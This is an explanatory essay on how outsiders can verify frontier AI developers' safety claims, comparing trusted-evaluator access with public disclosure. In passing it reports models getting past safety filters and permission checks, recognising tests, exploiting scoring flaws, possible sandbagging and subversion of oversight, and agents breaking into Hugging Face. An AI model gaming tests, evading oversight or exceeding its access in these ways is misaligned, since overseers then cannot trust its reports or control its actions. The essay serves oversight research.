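# Verifying frontier AI developers' safety claims: private access for trusted intermediaries or public disclosure

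## Safety claims and the two ways of checking them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes some account of the dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it does things nobody asked it to do, and of the safeguards the company has added. These accounts contain safety claims, which are the developer's statements that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. The developer has seen the evidence behind these claims, but most of the people who would suffer if they were false have not, so they need some other reason to believe them.

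One reason to doubt a developer's safety claims is that the company judging whether a model is safe enough to sell also earns money from selling it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, note that tobacco companies hid evidence of harm for about fifty years, and they expect AI developers to face similar incentives.

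A developer can also make a false safety claim in good faith. Anthropic's models carry filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to give feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's own disclosure. Roughly 50,000 people had this access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no one was alerted. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February 2026, while the filters were still off, it had published a risk rating of "very low", which it has since corrected to "low" for that month. The February analysis had left out the contractor platforms, and a careful reader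 could at most have noticed the omission.

Assurance is justified confidence that a safety claim is true. Evaluations, verification and audits can all contribute to it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. An audit is broader, with a qualified party systematically examining an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI audit" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and they grade these audits by how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

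A good evaluation result does not verify a safety claim by itself. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass them. The claim therefore also depends on an argument that the result applies outside the test, and outsiders need reasons to trust that argument as well as the score.

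### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in what would make them true. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, usually includes several kinds of claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released with stricter and looser safeguards, includes examples of four kinds.

The first concerns ability. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it falls short of a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The threshold matters as much as the test, and Anthropic had earlier changed its wording. The Next Web noted that the threshold went from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for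 scarce expertise. Falling below it is therefore a weaker assurance of safety than it was before the change.

A claim about behaviour concerns what the model does when it has the chance. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) from internal use, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks or, very rarely, launched helper programs with the checks disabled. The figure covers only monitored traffic, and the contractor platforms show that a company can be mistaken about how far its own systems reach.

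Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The value of this finding depends on who searched for jailbreaks, for how long and with what skill.

Other claims concern the company's own conduct. Anthropic says that external testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, and that it commits under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, to test its models regularly and publish the findings. Anyone can check whether the findings are published, but no experiment on the model could show whether a tester's warning ever changed a launch. To find that out, someone would have to read the records of the decision or talk to the people who made it.

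### The two channels and the forms between them

In the private channel, a developer gives a trusted intermediary privileged access, meaning access to models, data, documents or staff that the public does not have. The intermediary examines the material and publishes its conclusion. In the simplest case, it states only whether the claim holds. Outsiders need no expertise to use that statement, but they have to trust the intermediary.

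Under public disclosure, the developer publishes evaluation results, methods, incidents or policies, and anyone can check them for mistakes. The check does not depend on any one examiner being honest or competent, because others can examine the same material. But readers see only what the developer chose to publish, and they can seldom rerun a test from the published results.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two, and risk reports now often combine them. A system card reports on one model, while a risk report argues for a level of risk across a developer's models and gives the supporting evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* addresses sabotage by the company's own models through a series of claims. One concerns what to expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives of training, and another concerns what the company's alignment tests found. Outsiders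 can challenge any step in such an argument if the report includes the evidence for it.

METR, a non-profit that develops tests of dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's section on AI systems that automate research and development. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the process and the differences between the two versions. Readers of such a review get a published argument, a second opinion on it, and some indication of where that opinion relies on material they cannot see.

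METR tried a broader version with four developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report opens with a statement that the companies withheld nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This helps because a reader who finds a gap in a published report cannot tell whether it hides a trade secret or a bad result. Here METR, which knows what was withheld, vouches that it was unimportant, though the reader still has to take METR's word for that.

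Brundage and colleagues propose another split, in which the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full audit report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Combining private access with public disclosure also takes time. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on 14 August, and METR lists its reviews of two sections under 20 October and 5 November. The public therefore had Anthropic's argument for more than nine weeks before METR's first review was available.

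### Who takes part

Developers hold the evidence for their safety claims and mostly decide who sees it. Among the non-profit evaluators, METR works on autonomous AI systems, SecureBio on models' biological abilities, and Transluce and Redwood Research on how models behave and how to control them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reported that it told its readers that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

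Commercial evaluators sell testing or do it under contract. Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its models from inside Anthropic, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. Commercial and government testing can overlap. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced an agreement under which Scale would run tests it had developed jointly with the US center, then called the AI Safety Institute. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the government.

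Independent researchers work from outside the developer, using published documents and products that anyone can buy. People who rely on the results of safety checks, such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer pricing a policy or a legislator drafting a bill, can seldom run a serious test themselves and would rather use someone else's. The general public also depends on others' checks, but it has less influence over the developer because it has no contract to withhold.

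### From informal pilots to public pledges

In 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to draw out hidden abilities), and they never had the final version. METR later asked people not to call this work auditing. It said the tests were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, that it had no right or responsibility to disclose findings outside the companies, and that there was no formal expectation that the results would inform a launch. Governments also became involved that year. Anderljung and colleagues report that Britain had a taskforce with £100 million in funding and that 15 companies had signed voluntary White House commitments, which called for external red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Government institutes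 later tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) combined public disclosure with private access. It was published with an internal review and an independent one by METR (2025), which had read the unredacted text and interviewed key employees. In a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman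 of OpenAI promised similar access. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun these embedded assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described Anthropic's arrangement in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's programme but argued that it falls short of what Altman had promised.

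### What silence is worth

A small calculation helps show how much safer people should feel if an examiner inspects a developer and the public hears nothing bad afterwards. All its numbers are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, and it supposes that nobody ever raises a false alarm.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 safety claims are false. A private examiner finds the fault in 70% of the false claims (140) and tells the public about 90% of those (126). The public hears nothing about the remaining 874 claims, of which 74 are false, so the chance that any one of them is false is about 8%, down from 20% before the check.

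If an equally skilled examiner can speak only half the time, it exposes 70 false claims and 130 remain. A claim it hasn't challenged then has about a 14% chance of being false. Public readers see less and might find only 30% of the faults, but they always announce them, so the chance is about 15%.

| Who checks | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of telling the public | Share of false claims exposed | Chance that a claim is false, after silence |
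|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0% | 20% |
| Private examiner who usually tells | 70% | 90% | 63% | about 8% |
| Private examiner who tells half the time | 70% | 50% | 35% | about 14% |
| Public readers | 30% | 100% | 30% | about 15% |
| Public readers and the examiner who usually tells | – | – | 74% | about 6% |

In general, if *p* is the prior chance that the claim is false, *f* the chance of finding the fault and *r* the chance of reporting it once found, then the chance that the claim is false when no fault has been reported is *p*(1 − *fr*) / (1 − *pfr*). Only the product of *f* and *r* matters, so the lack of a report is weak evidence for the claim if either is low, as when an examiner with good access may not speak or when readers who can speak freely have nothing to examine. With these numbers, the private examiner has no advantage over the public if it reports fewer than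 about 43% of the faults it finds.

Both factors have been low in practice. Testers in the 2023 pilots had no right to disclose, so the public could learn nothing from their silence and the 20% would have stayed at 20%. Short testing periods lower the other factor. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio received four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, which therefore could not find faults outside that scope.

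The 6% figure for both channels holds only if they succeed and fail independently. If the public readers found only faults that the examiner was going to announce anyway, the figure would stay at 8%. It would drop below 2% if they found only faults that the examiner would have missed or kept quiet about. Adding a second channel is therefore most useful when the people in it check different things from those in the first.

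The calculation also holds the number of false claims fixed, which is too pessimistic in one respect. A developer that expects a competent examiner may invest in its safeguards earlier, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and so make fewer false claims. An examiner who reports a fault only to the developer can also help, because the claim becomes true once the developer repairs the fault, though outsiders never learn that it was false.

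## What outsiders need to know and what developers want from a review

An outside evaluator's chance of finding a fault depends largely on what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often get shallow access to the model, little information that they can verify, and days rather than weeks to work. They propose a common vocabulary for access that separates how far evaluators can reach into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

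### Depth, information and time

With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The developer can still give them much more than a paying customer gets, including several checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and a switch that turns off the safety filters. These help evaluators distinguish inability from refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, in which case a claim that it lacks the ability is false. But any set of prompts covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour).

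Grey-box access lets evaluators see and change some of the model's workings. They can fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects each next word, and see the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. The probabilities help evaluators study rare failures, because they can use them to estimate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one.

White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internals. They can read and alter activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They can use gradients, which show how small changes to the model would change its output, and they can train the model towards any objective. With these tools they can look for internal signs of deception or bring out abilities that prompting had not revealed.

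Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. A skilled evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities, and an evaluator with white-box access might recover some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site.

Developers also hold information that evaluators could not get by querying the model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, deployment, internal evaluations and safeguards, and a developer can disclose each sparingly or in full. It might list the topics it excluded from the training data or let evaluators search the datasets under supervision. It might share only the deployed model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and a list of its tools, or the whole design of the software that turns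 the model into an agent. It can describe its internal evaluations in yes-or-no assertions or hand over reports and transcripts. It can list its safeguards or reveal the exact thresholds at which its filters act.

The time frames in the taxonomy run from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had allowed more than that. In one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can build new tests, debug them and repeat the ones that failed. But the developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so the evaluators may end up with sound results for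 a version that is never released.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters that evaluators can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control of sampling and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, free choice of training objective and direct access to the filters |
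| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, safeguards and their performance | Adds tool and sampling settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | Adds dataset contents, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
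| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step-changes in ability, or launches that depend on the result |

A one-week evaluation falls short of even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly within developers' reach. Level 3 was still experimental in January 2026, when they found no case of outside evaluators using white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Some later arrangements go further on particular points. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its evaluators would work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internals of AI models, will have its own researchers do this work at OpenAI.

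More of one kind of access seldom makes up for a lack of another. Evaluators who have full internal reports but only a week may not get through them. A complete description of the training data may not help evaluators find a backdoor that shows up only in the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues do acknowledge that access to word probabilities can partly make up for limited time, since it lets evaluators get a precise estimate from fewer runs.

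### What a test of the model cannot show

Charnock and colleagues designed the taxonomy for tests of dangerous abilities. Most of its items concern the model, but many safety claims are about what the developer does with it. For example, no test of Anthropic's models would have revealed that the company's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms, because the fault was in a setting outside the model.

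Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how much evidence of this kind a reviewer may need. Apollo will examine whether models subvert their developer's control by covertly working against its efforts to oversee and correct them. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not draw it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can try to draw out subversion by testing a model. But it needs the training data and a record of what the developer changed during training to learn what training encouraged, and the monitoring records to learn what models did during internal use. In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promises selected material of all these kinds and conversations with researchers who can explain it.

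Logs of internal use show how a model behaves when it has real work and real permissions. For its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR received non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. But raw logs take a long time to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

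Incident records show how safeguards performed when something went wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, includes investigations of misalignment incidents alongside technical safeguards and operating practices in its guidelines for justifying a training run. An outsider would also want to know about near misses, and whether a safeguard or a person caught each problem, because a safeguard that stopped an agent is better evidence for a safety claim than an engineer who noticed the problem by chance.

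Staff often know things that no document records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not already approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch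 report.

To check how a company made a decision, a reviewer needs dated records of who saw which result and what they did next. If a developer claims it would delay a launch after a safeguard failed, the reviewer would look for a launch the company did delay, or for a release that went ahead a week after management learned of a failed test.

### What 300 clean runs leave open

Suppose a system card reports that a model had the chance to switch off its own monitoring in 300 test runs and never did. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which for small rates is about 3/*n*. With 300 runs, the bound is about 1% per run.

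The true failure rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. A test would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.01%, the rate Anthropic gives for misbehaviour in its monitored internal traffic, and even that rate would mean 100 failures in a million uses. The bound also assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of those that arise in use.

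Readers of a system card may not know which checkpoint the developer tested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint is evidence about the released model only if later training did not change the behaviour tested. To check this, an evaluator needs to know which version produced each result and needs enough access to the launch candidate to repeat a sample of the runs.

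A count of runs also doesn't show how hard anyone tried to make the model fail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and further attempts, can matter just as much. These findings concern ability, and OpenAI acknowledges that researchers know less about how the harness affects tests of misbehaviour. Still, a reader who knows neither the budget nor the harness cannot tell whether zero failures came from a demanding test or an easy one. An evaluator could find out by repeating the test with a stronger set-up, ideally on a fine-tuned or helpful-only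 version as well.

The developer may also have run tests that it did not report. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If the developer ran 20 such sets, the chance that at least one had no failures would be about 63%, and it could publish only that one. An evaluator would need the full list of tests and their results to rule this out. Charnock and colleagues note that METR once had to settle for an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

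The model may have recognised the test. Apollo examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead the company to block its deployment or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison set. If the same share of the 300 runs showed such signs and a cautious reader excluded them, 144 runs would remain and the upper bound would rise to about 2%. Evaluators need the reasoning traces to make this adjustment. They may also need activations, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

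Even the zero could be a scoring mistake. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. That error overstated the model's capability, but an automatic scorer could also miss a failure. An evaluator with access to the transcripts can check for this by reading a sample.

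A developer could answer several of these questions in the system card. Disclosing the checkpoint, the budget and the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognizing the test would reveal few secrets. But readers would still have to trust the answers, and someone would probably need private access to check the complete record of tests, the transcripts and the activations.

### What developers want

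Developers have their own reasons to invite a review. OpenAI has described outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a team finds what it expects to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its member companies' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and distinguishes three functions a review can serve.

For confirmation, reviewers examine the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, judge whether the tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results support its conclusion about safety. For example, they might ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. For robustness, reviewers use their own methods to try to disprove the conclusion. For supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

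OpenAI's current programme has elements of confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which is confirmation. Apollo will run its own tests, which adds robustness. Goodfire's work comes closest to supplementation because its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Supplementation can make a model safer, but the Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. An announcement that outsiders have assessed a model therefore leaves open whether they checked the developer's safety claims.

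The Forum wants reviews to give "actionable recommendations" that can inform a developer's decisions. It considers a review of test methods most valuable early on, while the developer can still change them. It is more reserved about replication, because rerunning a full set of tests takes considerable time and computing power, requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, and may be infeasible where it would reveal company secrets. The Forum also leaves the timing and depth of a review to the developer, which should choose those "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". An engineering team can reasonably decide when outside help is most useful to it, but leaving that choice to the developer makes review a weaker check on one that would rather avoid scrutiny.

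OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessments on 22 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company defines a safety case as a structured argument, built from specific safety claims, that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. The argument must also include its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence supports such cases and whether its teams followed the conditions in them, and to test its safeguards with grey-box access. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* adds dangerous abilities and serious misalignment incidents to the areas for assessment.

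The same document sets out seven principles. According to Punto Informatico, they include clearly defined and agreed questions; access proportionate to the task and within legal, security and intellectual-property limits; transparent methods; competent and independent evaluators; and responsible publication. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

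These principles would help keep a review focused and limit disruption to the company. But OpenAI also wants assessors to "identify risks we may have missed", which is hard to reconcile with its demand for agreed questions, because a company cannot write a precise question about a risk it has missed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as less expansive than METR's own proposal for such work. METR had written that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An employee can investigate an odd result even when it leads to a part of the system that nobody had planned to examine.

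### Where the parties' needs meet and clash

Regulators, researchers and the public each want something different from the same review.

| Party | What it wants | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Findings they can act on, time to fix faults, protection of secrets, little delay | Detailed private findings, early in development |
| Regulators | Results they can compare, proof that a company met its duties | The same tests for every company, plus logs and decision records |
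| Researchers | Methods they can reproduce | Prompts, scoring rules, settings and a model version that stays available |
| The public | A conclusion and a reason to trust it | A plain verdict, with the examiner's access, interests and limits |

A regulator's wish to compare models can conflict with its need to find out how dangerous each one is. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that without technical standards, evaluators design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Giving every model the same tasks, harness and budget would solve that, but OpenAI's playbook explains that a common harness may lack a feature one model needs to perform at its best, so the test understates what that model can do. A regulator that wants both to compare models and to know the most each can do has to ask for two tests. If it requires only comparable results, a developer could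 comply in full without measuring its model's maximum capability.

Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues for repeatable tests and expert evaluators as well as access in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a public test loses value once its questions and answers enter a model's training data, so OpenAI recommends private or new tasks where possible. Some transcripts also contain information that could help an attacker. Evaluators can partly address these problems by publishing the method, the scoring rules and retired tasks while keeping current tasks private. Other researchers can then criticise the design, but they can't reproduce the result.

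Whether developers should have time to fix a fault before it is made public depends on the fault. If an evaluator finds a jailbreak in a model already on sale, publishing it immediately would help attackers, so users are better off if the developer fixes it first, provided there is a deadline. Other findings, such as a company skipping a test it had promised to run, give attackers little to use. Keeping them secret mainly protects the company's reputation, and a regulator or customer would want to know at once.

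Outside tests are less likely to delay a launch if they run on a separate schedule. Much of the conflict over delay arises because the tests come in the last weeks before a launch, when every extra day costs the developer money. METR designed its joint assessment of four developers to recur periodically, independent of product releases. The UK AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing project independent of any one launch. Evaluators who already know the systems should also need less time when a new model arrives.

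The parties' interests are most alike in how evaluators should report their work. OpenAI's playbook says evaluators should report the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results. Developers need those details to reproduce and fix faults, regulators need them to judge whether two results are comparable, and researchers need them to criticise the method. The public has less use for the details but benefits from knowing that others can examine them.

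Some evidence will stay private in any case. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It gives evaluators access to this material instead. The public would need to know what an evaluator could not examine to judge its conclusion. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which it can do without revealing the confidential material.

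## The case for public disclosure

Advocates of public disclosure accept that some evidence has to stay private, but they want developers to publish by default and explain each omission. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, make this case for tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. They argue that developers present the results in documents that look like scientific papers but often omit the methodological details scientists need to check one another's work. To test its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark, into open-ended questions. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless they know exactly what changed.

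A private examiner could ask OpenAI for details of its safety tests, but publishing them is still useful because nobody knows in advance who will spot a problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) acknowledges that several developers already share many details of their tests with government institutes, but it still favours fuller public reports because a wider range of experts could then suggest improvements. Some of those experts will be critics whom no developer would invite. Publication also prevents a developer from limiting scrutiny to an examiner it picked for being friendly or not very good.

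Publication also puts a developer on record. xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyberattack tests. If xAI had shown the draft only to a consultant under a non-disclosure agreement, outsiders could not have made the comparison. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* makes the related point that because OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, people can criticise what the company intends as well as what its models do.

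Outsiders can also compare companies without asking permission. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. A reader who suspects favouritism can look up the quotations and rescore G42.

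### What developers publish

A safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will look for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. System cards and risk reports present the developer's findings, and incident notices describe what has since gone wrong. These documents are more useful together, because readers can check a system card against the promises in the framework, and an incident notice may show that the system card was wrong.

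A system card can mention a test without giving enough detail for anyone to judge it. STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 items in six groups, some of which apply only to tests with human graders or a human comparison group.

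| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, the origin of the grading criteria and the quality checks; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for a model that grades, which model, how it graded and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
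| Elicitation | The exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time and the techniques used to draw out the model's ability |
| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | How well people did, who they were and how the testers drew out their best performance; or why there was no human comparison and what replaced it |
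| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would prove it wrong and whether the developer registered this beforehand, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before launch, and notable disagreements |

With these items, a reader who sees 300 clean runs in a system card would also learn which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to make the model fail. The items on time and disagreement concern the company's conduct. A developer that gave its staff two days to interpret the results would have to say so. But STREAM grades the report, so a developer could get a good grade by fully documenting a poor test. The checklist also has no item for tests that the developer ran but left out of the report.

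### What California requires

In September 2025 California made some of these publications mandatory. Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers developers that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A California Assembly analysis of the bill calls it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

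A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses third parties to assess risks, secures unreleased models against theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

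When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model evading control. Many safety claims concern smaller harms, so this duty does not cover them. A summary can also satisfy the law while leaving out most of what STREAM recommends, because SB 53 encourages developers to follow the industry's best reporting practice but does not require them to do so or to have an outside audit.

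Developers may redact text when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers learn that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator with the power to demand the original could later check whether the developer gave the real reason.

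SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so it deters lies and carelessness more than honest mistakes. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

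Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's public records law does not apply to these documents, and the public will get only an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027.

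Delay in reporting an incident can harm people outside the company. An incident in June 2026 involved OpenAI and an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least 72 days after it occurred. Until then, the government had no warning from OpenAI that would have prompted it to examine the portal, preserve its records or ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. Anyone deciding in August whether to trust OpenAI's safety claims also lacked evidence that the company already had.

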